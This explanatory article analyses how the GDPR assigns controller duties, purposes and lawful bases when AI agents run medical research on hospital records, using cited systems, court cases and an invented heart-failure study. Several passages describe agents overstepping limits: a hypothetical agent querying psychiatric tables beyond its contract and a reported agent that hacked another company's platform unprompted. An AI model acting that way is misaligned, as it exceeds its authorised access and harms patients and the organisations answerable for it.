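# Data protection in fully automated medical research: controllers, purposes and lawful bases under the GDPR

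## What an automated medical research pipeline does and which GDPR rules it meets

An automated research pipeline is software in which AI agents conduct a study from question to written result with little or no human input at each step. In medicine, such a pipeline can search the literature, propose hypotheses, pick variables from a hospital database, write and run the statistical analysis, and draft the paper. An EU hospital that runs one on patient records must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of information about people, which has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall on whoever decides why and how to use the information, and most of those decisions should be made before anyone opens the data. A pipeline makes some of them during a run, which causes most of the legal difficulty.

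An agent, in this context, is an AI system built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and uses tools such as databases and code. A chatbot answers one turn at a time, whereas an agent, as the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* explains, pursues a goal through many cycles of acting and observing, and revises its plan along the way. In many of these systems, the language model does not access databases directly. It issues a request, and ordinary software runs the request and returns the result. The data protection implications depend heavily on that result, which can be a table of patients or a single number.

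### From goal to draft

A run begins with a goal, which may be as narrow as one hypothesis or as wide as a disease. So far, people have mostly set that goal. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) makes this point about earlier demonstrations, including Google's AI co-scientist, which works on goals that scientists give it. In five runs, the system in that paper formulated its own question, ran the experiments on a laptop, then wrote and revised a paper. Once a run had begun, people sent it only fixed messages, which restarted it when it hit a usage limit or passed on a review. These runs were not medical research, but a system could choose a medical question in the same way.

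The next stage is the literature search. *NVAITC AI Scientist* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kosmos, a discovery system from 2025, reads roughly 1,500 papers per run. This stage involves little personal data beyond authors' names and an occasional case report about one recognisable patient.

A pipeline can generate hypotheses from that reading alone. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes the co-scientist as working this way. Several agents generate hypotheses, criticise them and refine them through a tournament, and human experts and laboratory experiments then test the remaining hypotheses. Other systems analyse data first and form hypotheses from what they find. If the data are patient records, the pipeline has accessed them before it had any hypothesis that could justify the access.

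Substantial processing of personal data begins with data selection. The agent reads the database's schema (the list of tables and columns, which contains no patient records), decides who belongs in the study and which variables it needs, and writes a query. Running the query involves reading patient records, even if it returns only a count. The agent then analyses the data, usually in a loop in which it repairs failed code and runs further tests suggested by earlier results. Finally, it writes up the results in tables, figures and prose. These mostly describe groups, but a table cell covering only two patients can still identify them.

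Notes and logs are easy to overlook because they are not a stage of the research. A pipeline keeps queries, error messages, intermediate files and sometimes general lessons for its next study. Some of this material is harmless configuration, but it may also include a file with one row per patient.

### Pipelines that never open a patient record

Many medical pipelines raise few GDPR questions. One is *EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025), which studies how epidemics spread using simulated patients. Starting from a prompt, its agents review literature, derive equations, simulate outbreaks on networks and write a finished manuscript, for about $1.57 a study.

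*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a case nearer the border. A human expert in genetics guided an agent as it analysed statistics from experiments that perturb genes, along with data from Open Targets, a resource that aggregates evidence linking genes to diseases. In the fifth round, the agent proposed that "relay genes", which many other genes regulate and which in turn regulate many others, are disproportionately involved in disease. Later rounds added supporting evidence from rare immune disorders. Some of the data came from studies of real patients, but the agent saw only summaries, and summaries over large groups will usually count as anonymous. It matters that the agent formed its hypothesis from the data, partway through the analysis. Using the same process on hospital records would be ordinary exploratory science but a much harder legal case.

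### Pipelines that work on patient records

Huang and colleagues, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and a university hospital in Taichung, Taiwan, tested their own system on a genome-wide association study, which scans the genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease, in this case hypertension. They used genotypes linked to the hospital records of 286,422 people, all of whom had given written consent. The study was not subject to the GDPR, so it is evidence about the technique but not about compliance in Europe.

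A team member sent a request in plain language through the chat app Telegram. The agent drafted an analysis specification and a database query, and the team approved the query. Only the broker, a separate piece of software, had access to the raw records. It extracted the patients, ran the statistics in isolated containers and returned counts, quality measures and plots. The agent received no patient rows, linkable identifiers or free-text clinical notes, and its language model ran on the premises. The agent planned the study, launched and monitored the jobs, drew the plots and drafted a full manuscript. It also caught its own coding error, which had silently excluded every patient from the analysis. People also set the question, approved launches, interpreted the findings and kept the decision on publication.

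The team also caught the error that mattered most. The agent had at first defined hypertension by blood-pressure readings, while the hospital's clinical geneticists used diagnosis codes and prescriptions. As a result, the agent labelled 3,950 people hypertensive whom the experts had not. The team asked for a medication audit, which found blood-pressure drugs in the records of only 125 of them, and then told the agent to drop the rest from the case group and start again. After that, both analyses picked out the same known genes. It is less clear how well the patients matched, since the corrected agent cohort had 81,076 cases and 148,513 controls, against 109,782 and 176,640 in the experts' reference. The audit matters for data protection because it led the agent, halfway through the study, to query prescription histories that its first definition had not required.

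Before the hypertension study, the team had used the system to study blood sugar, body mass and blood lipids, and each project left reusable skills and configurations for the next. The agent's logs tracked each run, and Huang and colleagues list versions of the phenotype files among the material the agent maintained. These files have a row for each person, with an ID and blood pressure. Maintaining them is hard to reconcile with a policy of returning only aggregates, unless the agent handled only references to the files, not their contents.

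Keeping patient rows away from the agent limits who sees them, but the broker still processed personal data when it read the records of a very large number of people to run a query that an agent had written.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research*, automated more of the paperwork. Their system, CARIS, takes a research topic, asks the user questions, searches PubMed, defines the patient group, extracts a dataset, drafts the application to the ethics committee, trains prediction models and writes the report. They tested it on 83,101 intensive-care cases from a Boston hospital, 100,474 surgical cases from Seoul and a small synthetic dataset. Planning and ethics paperwork took around two to two and a half hours, modelling took five minutes to ten hours, and the report took five to ten minutes.

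Experts reviewed the ethics documents in three or four rounds and made 19 revisions, many to outcome definitions and the rules on whom to include. In a final check, the documents for two of the three tasks still lacked statements on conflicts of interest and regulatory compliance. An AI judge rated the finished reports 96% complete, while a human judge rated them 82% complete. This gap is a reason not to let one model approve another's work.

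Two features of CARIS would matter in a European hospital. First, in the workflow Kim and colleagues describe, the agent extracts the dataset before it drafts the ethics application. This does little harm with research datasets already prepared for outside use, but with a hospital's live records, the agent would extract the data before the study had ethics approval. Second, CARIS accessed its language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, over the internet on an outside company's servers. The design returns only processed results to the model and the user, so whether the company receives personal data depends on what those results contain.

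Some developers aim to remove humans from the run altogether. *VERITAS* (2026) takes a clinical hypothesis in plain language and tests it on patients' imaging data, producing the plan, code, statistics and charts with "zero human intervention" between hypothesis and conclusion, though domain experts validated the reference answers for its benchmark. *FastOMOP* (2026) describes agents that turn questions into queries over records in a common format, and its tests included real records from an NHS hospital trust in Lancashire. Hospital networks covering nearly a billion patients in 83 countries already use that format, so a pipeline built for one hospital could in principle run at hundreds. The pilot evaluation *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* warns that an agent can produce plausible output with methodological errors that a non-expert will not see.

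### The GDPR's terms, and the plan behind them

*Personal data* is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and *processing* covers nearly anything done with it, including storing, retrieving and deleting. *Health data* is personal data about a person's health. It belongs to the special categories of data that Article 9 GDPR forbids processing unless an exception applies. *Pseudonymised data* can be tied to a person only with additional information that is kept separately, such as a hospital's key matching code numbers to names. For the hospital, it remains personal data. *Anonymous data* is data from which no one can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to it. A *secure processing environment* is a controlled computer system where approved users can analyse data but cannot take it away.

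Responsibility under the GDPR depends on who makes the decisions. The *controller* is the person or body that decides the purposes of processing personal data and the *essential means*, which are core choices such as which data to process, about whom, for how long and who has access. A *processor* is a separate body that handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions, as a cloud host normally does. Bodies that decide the purposes and essential means together are *joint controllers*.

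Under *purpose limitation*, a controller collects data for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Using them for another purpose is *further processing*. Under the *presumption of compatibility*, the GDPR does not treat further processing for scientific research as incompatible with the original purpose, provided safeguards are in place.

Every processing operation also needs a *lawful basis*, meaning at least one of the six grounds in Article 6 GDPR, which include consent, a task in the public interest and legitimate interests. Processing health data requires an *Article 9 exception* as well. *Broad consent* covers a described *area of research*, such as oncology, and is given before the individual projects are known. Later projects must stay within that area.

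*Data minimisation* means that a controller may process only the data needed for the purpose. An *impact assessment* (in full, a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA) is the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

To follow these rules, a controller needs a plan. Article 5 requires it to specify its purposes when it collects the data, and Article 13 requires it to tell people those purposes at the same time. Under Article 28, the contract with a processor must state the purpose, the type of data and the categories of people concerned. Article 35 requires the impact assessment to be done before the processing. It is also hard to say which data are necessary without first stating the purpose.

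In an ordinary study, a researcher sets out the question, the patients and the variables in a protocol, an ethics committee reads it, and the legal documents copy from it. The GDPR does not require a person to carry out each step by hand, and its recitals accept that researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. It does assume that someone answerable has made the main choices beforehand and can show them to a regulator on request. With an automated pipeline, the fullest record of those choices may be a log that the software wrote afterwards.

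### An invented case: the heart-failure study

In this invented example, a university hospital in the EU holds pseudonymised care records of 200,000 patients. The hospital instructs a pipeline hosted by an outside vendor to find factors that predict heart failure. Over a weekend, without intervention by hospital staff, the pipeline proposes 300 hypotheses, requests 40 variables including psychiatric prescriptions and postcode, runs 1,200 analyses, drafts a paper and saves notes for its next run.

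The requests are all plausible. Some psychiatric drugs can harm the heart, and a postcode is a rough proxy for poverty, so a cardiologist might have asked for psychiatric data and postcodes and defended the choice in a protocol. But the hospital wrote only one sentence in advance, about heart failure, and a lot depends on how much that sentence decided. It did not mention psychiatry, the 300 hypotheses did not exist on Friday, and the notes may be used in a study that nobody has thought of yet.

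The case goes slightly beyond what any one of the systems above did. The Taichung agent worked on a larger population and carried skills from study to study, but people approved its queries. VERITAS ran without human involvement but started from a given hypothesis. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* chose their own questions but had no contact with patients. Combining these abilities seems to depend on engineering and a hospital's willingness to allow it.

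### Where the rules come from

The GDPR applies directly in every member state, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on its meaning, but it does not settle every question about research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, issues guidance on the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) stress that there is "ample room" for supplementary EU and national law, but do not cover that law. National law matters a great deal for hospitals, because member states can authorise research on health data by statute and add their own conditions. The same heart-failure study could therefore be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

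The EDPB adopted the draft Guidelines for public consultation on 15 April 2026, with comments open until 25 June (EDPB, 2026, press announcement). The draft covers topics including what counts as scientific research, when researchers may reuse data and how to divide responsibility. It is the best available evidence of how the authorities that enforce the GDPR read its research rules, but it does not bind the courts, and the wording can change until the EDPB adopts a final text.

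On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that would amend several digital laws at once. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the GDPR amendments would narrow the definition of personal data, let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI systems, and streamline impact assessments. Both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to the proposal.

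The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the proposed new definition of personal data in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EU Regulators Issue Opinion on Revisions of GDPR and Other Data Laws*). The Council had hoped to agree a position in June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from AAVIT, an industry association that welcomed the delay. The Council reached agreement on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had kept the GDPR's existing definition and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation.

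Talks between the institutions cannot start until the Parliament has a position too. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal and were aiming to vote in February 2027, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws*. That timetable now looks doubtful because the Parliament's negotiations have paused over divisions inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 notice from Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, which wants the reform to go further. The GDPR applies to pipelines as it stands until both institutions adopt a common text.

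## Who is responsible when an AI chooses the question and the data

In the heart-failure example, nobody at the hospital chose the 40 variables, and nobody read the 300 hypotheses before the pipeline tested them. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, which Article 4(7) defines as the person or body that, alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. Choosing the question and the data is close to the core of that definition. The software made many of those choices over the weekend, but software cannot be a controller.

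Whether an organisation is a controller or a processor depends more on the facts than on labels. A regulator will ask who made the choices, even if a contract calls the company a processor. The EDPB, in its draft Guidelines on research, describes the roles as functional and expects each organisation to assess its own role for each processing operation and to be able to justify its conclusion. A hospital can be the controller for one step of a project and have no role in the next.

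The controller must decide the essential means of processing, such as which data to use, but it can leave practical matters, such as the choice of software, to a processor. This division is easy to apply to a statistics package, which analyses the variables a person enters. It is harder to apply to an automated pipeline, because a hospital that picks the software may also have accepted, without knowing it, whatever variables the software selects.

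### Why the agent is not the controller

Under Article 4(7), a controller can be a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". The Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in C-638/23 concerned an administrative office of the Tyrol regional government in Austria that had no legal personality. The Court accepted that national law may designate such an office as a controller, provided the office can fulfil a controller's duties towards the people concerned. An AI agent fails that condition because, although it might draft a decent reply to a patient who asks what data the hospital holds, it cannot pay compensation, answer to a regulator in its own name or be sued.

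In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) classes agents as "means" of processing. On this view, a hospital that uses an agent has chosen a means of processing and remains the controller, whatever form the technology takes. It must ensure compliance, manage the new risks from the agent and judge whether the effects on people are proportionate. The AEPD accepts that an agent can widen the range of data and people involved, and even introduce new purposes, but treats these as problems for the controller to manage.

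The AEPD suggests working out an outside company's role by asking what its relationship with the controller would be if the same work were done without agents. If a clinic's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer, the clinic and the insurer are separate controllers, as they would be if a clerk had sent the file. A service that receives no personal data, such as a literature database, has no role under the GDPR. A language-model provider that receives personal data as part of the study is a processor, and so is a company that hosts the whole agent.

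The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which applies the UK's version of the GDPR, took the same position in its January 2026 report on agentic AI. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that organisations may try to blame an agent for errors, and it rejects the idea that agents are legal entities. It concedes that developers and deployers do not fully control what these systems do, but they do control whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate.

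*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it. But people had chosen the purpose of this simpler system, so the case did not test software that picks its own questions.

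### Who decides in a research project

For research, the EDPB looks mainly at the protocol. A body that actively helps write it, and so determines the purpose and essential means, will normally be a controller. Funding the study does not by itself make a body a controller, and neither does advising on the protocol as an independent expert or an ethics committee.

An organisation can be a controller without accessing the data. The sponsor of a clinical trial mostly handles pseudonymised records, while the trial sites hold the names. The sponsor is still a controller because it determines the trial's purpose and how it works. The hospital in the heart-failure example would therefore remain a controller even if the pipeline ran entirely on the vendor's servers and sent back only a finished paper.

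Individual researchers normally act under the authority of the institution that employs them, so the hospital is the controller, not the cardiologist who typed the prompt. The EDPB makes an exception for some research at small healthcare facilities and for researchers who work fully independently, with no affiliation to any research organisation. Under its older general guidance, Guidelines 07/2020, an employee who takes data for their own purposes is also a controller. This would apply to a doctor who ran the pipeline on hospital records for a private start-up.

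The protocol test assumes that someone wrote a protocol. In the Taichung hypertension study, the agent drafted the analysis specification and people approved the query before it ran. In a similar EDPB example, a survey company advises a university team on which questions to ask, but the team makes the final choice, so the university is the controller and the company is a processor. The same reasoning should apply to advice from software, and the approval gives the hospital a record of its decision.

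The heart-failure hospital approved only one sentence, but it also made a decision about the data when it granted access. Someone at the hospital connected the pipeline to the records of 200,000 patients, including psychiatric prescriptions and postcodes. That determined which patients and which data the software could reach, and the pipeline made its 40 choices within those limits. Granting access is a firmer basis for the hospital's responsibility than the idea that it adopted each of those choices afterwards.

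### When two bodies decide together

The EDPB identifies joint controllers by asking whether the processing would be possible without each body's involvement, or whether their contributions are inseparable. Bodies that write a protocol together may all be joint controllers, even if only one of them carries out the research. A body that signs up to a protocol another body has already written may be the other's processor rather than a joint controller.

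The Court of Justice has interpreted joint control broadly. In C-210/16 (2018), a German education company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook used cookies to collect data about the page's visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics, which the company could choose by criteria such as age or location. The Court held the company jointly responsible with Facebook, although the company never saw the underlying data. A hospital that sets the parameters of an analysis and receives only aggregates is in a similar position, so it remains responsible even if a broker keeps individual patient records from its staff.

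C-25/17, decided a month later, concerned Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes on the people they visited while preaching door to door. The Court held that their religious community could be a joint controller with them because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, even if it had no access to the notes and had given no written instructions about them. An institution that starts an activity for its own purposes can therefore be responsible for data that others choose to record. By the same reasoning, giving an AI only a brief prompt would not help a hospital avoid being a controller.

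Case C-604/22 (2024) is the most useful for judging a vendor's responsibility. IAB Europe, an advertising trade association, had written a standard for recording whether internet users accept personalised advertising. The Court held that the association could be a joint controller for the recording of those preferences, because it influenced the processing for its own purposes. That responsibility did not automatically extend to what websites and advertisers later did with the preferences.

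A pipeline vendor also influences the processing, since the pipeline's design affects which variables the agent requests. If the vendor earns only a fee, it has no purpose of its own in studying heart failure, so joint control is unlikely. The vendor could become a joint controller if it fixed the choice of data so that every study also produced something it wanted for itself.

### Four arrangements

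The table applies these tests to the ways a hospital is most likely to run a pipeline. It assumes that the records count as personal data for the vendor, which depends on whether the vendor could identify anyone.

| Arrangement | Likely roles | What could change them |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital runs the pipeline on its own servers | The hospital is the sole controller | An outside language-model service that receives personal data would be a processor |
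| A vendor hosts the pipeline and the hospital sets the goal | The hospital is the controller, the vendor a processor | The vendor starts using the data for its own ends |
| Several hospitals and a company set the goal and share access to their databases | All are joint controllers for the shared study | One partner runs a follow-up study alone and becomes its sole controller |
| A vendor reuses the data or findings for its own products | The vendor is a controller for the reuse, the hospital for the original study | The vendor receives only findings that are already anonymous |

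In the hosted arrangement, the hospital needs to know what it is approving. Under Guidelines 07/2020, a processor may offer a standard service, but the controller must receive a detailed description of it and make the final decision on how the processing works. A general promise to "find insights" would not give the hospital enough detail to do that. The AEPD adds that the hospital should document the data flows, identify every outside company and check the chain of sub-processors behind the vendor. Where the impact on people could be serious, it also recommends tests and a review of incidents reported by other customers.

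The consortium arrangement resembles the EDPB's example of a drug company, several university hospitals and a research institute that study lymphoma treatment under a common protocol. They query each other's databases through a shared interface without pooling the records. All are joint controllers for the study, but each hospital is separately responsible for the data it uses to provide care. In later sub-projects, only the partners that take part are joint controllers. When the company then develops a drug by itself, it alone is responsible for that work.

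A pipeline would make those boundaries harder to follow. If it moved from one question to the next during a single run, it could start a sub-project before the partners had agreed which of them were taking part. They would need to settle this in advance. Article 26 requires them to divide their duties in an arrangement and make its essence available to patients. They may rely on different lawful bases. Whatever the arrangement provides, a patient can exercise their rights against any of them.

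Contract labels are most likely to mislead when a vendor reuses the hospital's data. If the vendor trains its next product on the hospital's records, it is pursuing its own purpose and needs its own lawful basis. The hospital may also be accountable if it agreed to the reuse, since handing over the data is itself processing. Anonymous findings, such as a list of risk factors, fall outside the GDPR, although anonymisation is itself processing and has to comply. The notes that the pipeline saved in the heart-failure example could be anonymous or could contain personal data. A general lesson about missing blood-pressure readings would raise no problem, but the vendor would become a controller if it used a file with one row per patient in its work for another hospital.

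The EU AI Act assigns roles differently from the GDPR, so a hospital cannot use its role under the Act to determine whether it is a controller. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act has no legal definition of an agent and places duties on an AI system's provider and deployer. A hospital that built its own agent on a bought-in language model could be both, while the model's developer would have separate duties. The paper recommends that providers list an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. This list would also help a hospital show who the controller is.

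### When an agent exceeds its instructions

A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. If it breaks the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing, it counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10). According to the EDPB, such a processor goes beyond its instructions by determining its own purposes and the essential means.

Suppose the hospital's contract had limited the vendor to cardiology records, and the agent had also queried the psychiatric tables because they improved its predictions. Article 28(10) would not apply if the agent ran on the hospital's own servers, because there would be no separate processor and the query would be the hospital's own processing. The rule about employees who take data for private ends would not apply either, because an agent has no private ends.

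If the vendor hosts the pipeline, it is less certain whether the vendor is a controller. The vendor has breached its instructions, and the choice of data is an essential means, which supports treating it as a controller. But Article 28(10) refers to purposes *and* means, and the query still served the hospital's purpose. If the vendor exceeded its instructions by accident, it is probably better regarded as a processor in breach. If it noticed the behaviour and let it continue because the extra data improved its product, it would have its own purpose and become a controller. The Court of Justice has not ruled on an agent that exceeds its instructions.

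The hospital may be responsible for the excess in either case. The leading judgment is C-683/21, from December 2023, which concerned a Lithuanian public health centre's plan to acquire a COVID-19 tracking app. The company that developed the app released it to the public, but the centre never bought it. The Lithuanian regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The Court held that a body that commissions an app and helps to determine its purposes and means can be a controller even if it processed no data and never agreed to the release, unless it expressly objected before the release.

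The Court also held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf. The controller is not liable, however, if the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way incompatible with the framework the controller had set, or if nobody could reasonably conclude that the controller had consented.

A hospital that gives the agent less precise instructions will find it harder to rely on these exceptions and will have to answer for more of the agent's conduct. A hospital that had listed the permitted tables could argue that a psychiatric query was incompatible with its framework. The hospital in the example asked only for factors that predict heart failure, and a query about drugs that can harm the heart easily falls within that request.

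### Fines and compensation

Breaching the GDPR's basic principles, including purpose limitation and the rules on health data, can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for breaches of organisational duties, such as those on impact assessments, processor contracts and arrangements between joint controllers. A vendor that becomes a controller by reusing patient data therefore risks a fine up to the higher maximum.

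Many university hospitals are public bodies, and each member state may decide whether regulators can fine public bodies. German federal law generally exempts public authorities, while Irish law caps fines on many public bodies at €1 million. A regulator can still order a public hospital to stop the processing, which may harm a research project more than a fine would.

Regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach, as the Court confirmed in C-683/21. In C-807/21 (Deutsche Wohnen), decided the same day, it held that a regulator need not trace the breach to a particular person or show that management knew of it, as long as the company could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the rules. A hospital would therefore have a poor defence if it argued only that nobody there knew what the agent was doing. It might still avoid a fine if it had restricted the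 agent sensibly and the agent got round the restrictions in a way that no one could have anticipated. That argument is getting harder to make as agents' unexpected behaviour is reported. Reed and colleagues, for example, cite a July 2026 press report about an OpenAI agent that hacked another company's platform without being told to.

Under Article 82, a person who suffers material or non-material damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from any controller involved. A processor is liable only if it breached a duty that the GDPR places on processors, or acted outside or contrary to the controller's lawful instructions. The controller escapes liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. In C-741/21, from April 2024, a German company had kept sending marketing letters to a lawyer who had objected to them, and blamed an employee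 for not following its instructions. The Court held that this was not enough to escape liability. By the same reasoning, a hospital will struggle to escape liability by arguing that its AI agent did not follow instructions.

Where several bodies are liable for the same damage, each is liable to the patient for the full amount, and one that pays it can recover the others' shares. If a table in the published heart-failure paper exposed one patient's psychiatric treatment, the patient could sue the hospital without working out whether the error came from the prompt, the vendor's software or the language model. The patient would still have to prove damage, since a breach alone does not give a right to compensation.

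### Whether the law fits agents

Reed and colleagues see no gap in responsibility. A controller determines the purposes and means of processing, and they argue that deciding to use an agent that can determine these is itself a decision about purposes and means. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, funded the research project. The conclusion does not obviously favour Microsoft, though, because it leaves the company's customers responsible but supports more duties for developers.

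The enforcement cases that Reed and colleagues cite are less conclusive than their argument. They include the Italian regulator's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023 and actions in several countries against Clearview AI, which had scraped more than three billion images of faces. In both cases, people at the company had chosen the purpose and launched the product. Reed and colleagues say that only the human user sets the goal, and that the user delegates to the agent the choice of how to reach it. A pipeline that proposes 300 hypotheses of its own begins to set the goal itself, and one that picks the disease would set it entirely.

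Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026), in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, see a "profound and growing mismatch" between autonomous agents and the GDPR. The GDPR assumes that a human controller decides in advance what data to collect, how to use them and when to delete them. Agents are designed to create their own intermediate steps, so nobody can predict their path. An agent that starts by counting steps on a fitness tracker might later infer burnout or a heart condition, and on this view it cannot pause mid-task for someone to check whether the new use is lawful. The National Law Review's *When 'Agentic AI' Meets Data Protection Laws* (2026) sets out their argument at greater length.

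Whether an agent pauses for human approval is a design choice, which the hospital makes or accepts when it buys the system. The Taichung team approved the query before the broker ran it, and the AEPD's recommended controls include checkpoints for human intervention and limits on the number of steps. The National Law Review article also reports the counterargument that a controller can comply by declaring a broad objective at the start. That would identify who is responsible, because somebody has to declare the objective, but the objective may still not be specific enough for purpose limitation.

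The two camps are partly answering different questions. Reed and colleagues explain who bears the controller's duties, while Fenwick and colleagues doubt that anyone can perform them. The two points are compatible, and Reed and colleagues come close to accepting both. They argue that responsibility without knowledge or control may become unworkable, since the developer knows the model's weaknesses, the hospital knows how it will use the system, and neither has all the information. They also warn that some organisations may avoid close monitoring because it produces evidence against them. They propose keeping the user primarily responsible and giving companies further up the supply chain duties that match their contribution to the risk.

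Ana Beduschi, a law professor at Exeter, takes a middle position. According to the University of Exeter's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she considers the GDPR still appropriate but wants stronger accountability, including documentation, audits, continuous monitoring and human oversight suited to how autonomous the agent is. This is the most practical of the three positions for a hospital, which can adopt all these measures without waiting for new legislation.

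### Naming the controller in legislation

A legislature can avoid much of this argument by naming the controller in law, and the EDPB treats such a designation as decisive. The Commission's proposed European Biotech Act, published on 16 December 2025, would do this for clinical trials of medicines. It would amend the Clinical Trials Regulation to identify as controllers both sponsors (the bodies responsible for a trial) and investigators (who run it at each site).

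*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 3/2026* (2026) welcomed the rule but asked the legislators to clarify when sponsors and investigators are sole controllers and when they are joint controllers. Without that clarification, a patient would know that both are responsible but not which of them must do what. The proposal would also oblige both to follow the authorised protocol. A pipeline that changed the variables during a trial could therefore put them in breach, even if the change were scientifically justified.

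The proposal would also require sponsors to assess the risks AI poses to patient safety and data integrity, and to describe the AI's purpose and use in the protocol, according to the law firm Sidley's *European Biotech Act I*. That would put in writing, before the trial starts, much of what the heart-failure hospital left to the software.

None of this would apply to the heart-failure study, which uses existing care records and gives nobody a medicine. The proposal is still under negotiation. According to a notice from the Council of the EU, the clinical-trial amendments were due for discussion on 9 and 10 July 2026, and member states had until 17 July to propose changes.

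## Whether automated work counts as scientific research

The GDPR gives researchers more freedom with personal data than it gives most other controllers, and a controller that wants this freedom must be able to show that its purpose is scientific research. In the heart-failure example, the hospital has a draft paper with tables, a methods section and a conclusion. An agent can produce all of these without anyone doing what researchers ordinarily do, so the paper's appearance is weak evidence that the hospital's purpose is scientific research.

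If the weekend's work was scientific research, the hospital may be able to:

- reuse care records under the presumption of compatibility
- store the data for longer
- use the Article 9 exception for research, where EU or national law provides for it
- rely on broad consent
- give the research significant weight if it relies on legitimate interests
- avoid informing every patient individually in some situations
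- refuse some requests to erase data and some objections to its use.

Each rule has its own conditions, and all of them require safeguards for patients. If the work does not count as research, the hospital could still try to justify it under the ordinary rules, but that is considerably harder for health data collected during care.

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Under Recital 159, the term should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The EDPB adds in its draft Guidelines that the term may not be stretched beyond its common meaning, and that only "genuinely scientific" work qualifies. It lists six factors for judging whether work does. A controller whose work meets all six can presume that the work is scientific research. If the work meets only some, the controller must justify calling it scientific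 research, and each factor met strengthens the justification.

### A methodical approach

The EDPB expects researchers to formulate and test hypotheses systematically, for example under a comprehensive research plan. It allows exploratory or preliminary work to start from a stated objective instead of a hypothesis. The hospital's one-sentence request for factors that predict heart failure is such an objective. The study can therefore qualify as scientific research even though none of the 300 hypotheses existed on Friday.

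Under the allowance, the hospital doesn't need a hypothesis, but it still needs a method. Its plan would have to set out how the pipeline defines heart failure, how it generates hypotheses, how many analyses it may run and how it separates leads from findings. If the pipeline derives a hypothesis from a pattern in the records and tests it on the same records, the test mostly detects the same pattern again. If the paper then presents the result as a confirmed hypothesis, the hospital can hardly defend the study as exploratory.

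Pipelines can log every query and failed analysis, which human researchers often do not. But a log would not have exposed the main error in the Taichung hypertension study, where the agent consistently applied a poor definition of the disease.

### What 1,200 analyses produce by chance

If none of the 1,200 analyses in the example concerned a real effect, each would still have a 5% chance of looking significant at the usual 5% threshold, so the pipeline would produce an average of 1,200 × 0.05 = 60 false positives. Overlap between the analyses would not change this average, but it would make the actual number less predictable.

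Some effects will presumably be real. If 100 are, and each analysis has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the pipeline will find about 80 true effects and 55 false ones. Roughly two in five of its positive results would be wrong, and a reader could not identify them from the p-values alone.

Choosing between versions of an analysis adds to the problem. The example allows four analyses per hypothesis. If the four were independent and the pipeline kept whichever looked best, a false hypothesis would have a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% chance of gaining support. If all 300 hypotheses were false, about 56 would gain support. Real variants of one analysis share most of their data, so the true figure would be lower, but still above the 15 expected from one test per hypothesis.

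Statisticians have standard corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 1,200, or about 0.00004. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k* / 1,200, and keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values. This holds the expected share of false results among those kept to at most 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

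Both corrections require the true number of tests. If the software ran 1,200 tests but the draft mentions only 20, a reviewer who applies Bonferroni to those 20 will use a threshold 60 times too lenient. The hospital would therefore have to show that the paper reports the full count and that the software set its correction method before it had the results.

Corrections for multiple testing deal only with chance. Psychiatric prescriptions might predict heart failure because patients who visit doctors frequently get more prescriptions and more diagnoses of every kind, and with 200,000 patients even a small bias like this can produce a result that passes a very strict significance threshold. Holding back half the patients for a second test would catch many chance findings, but the same bias would appear in both halves. Data from another hospital would be a better check.

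### Formulaic papers from a public health survey

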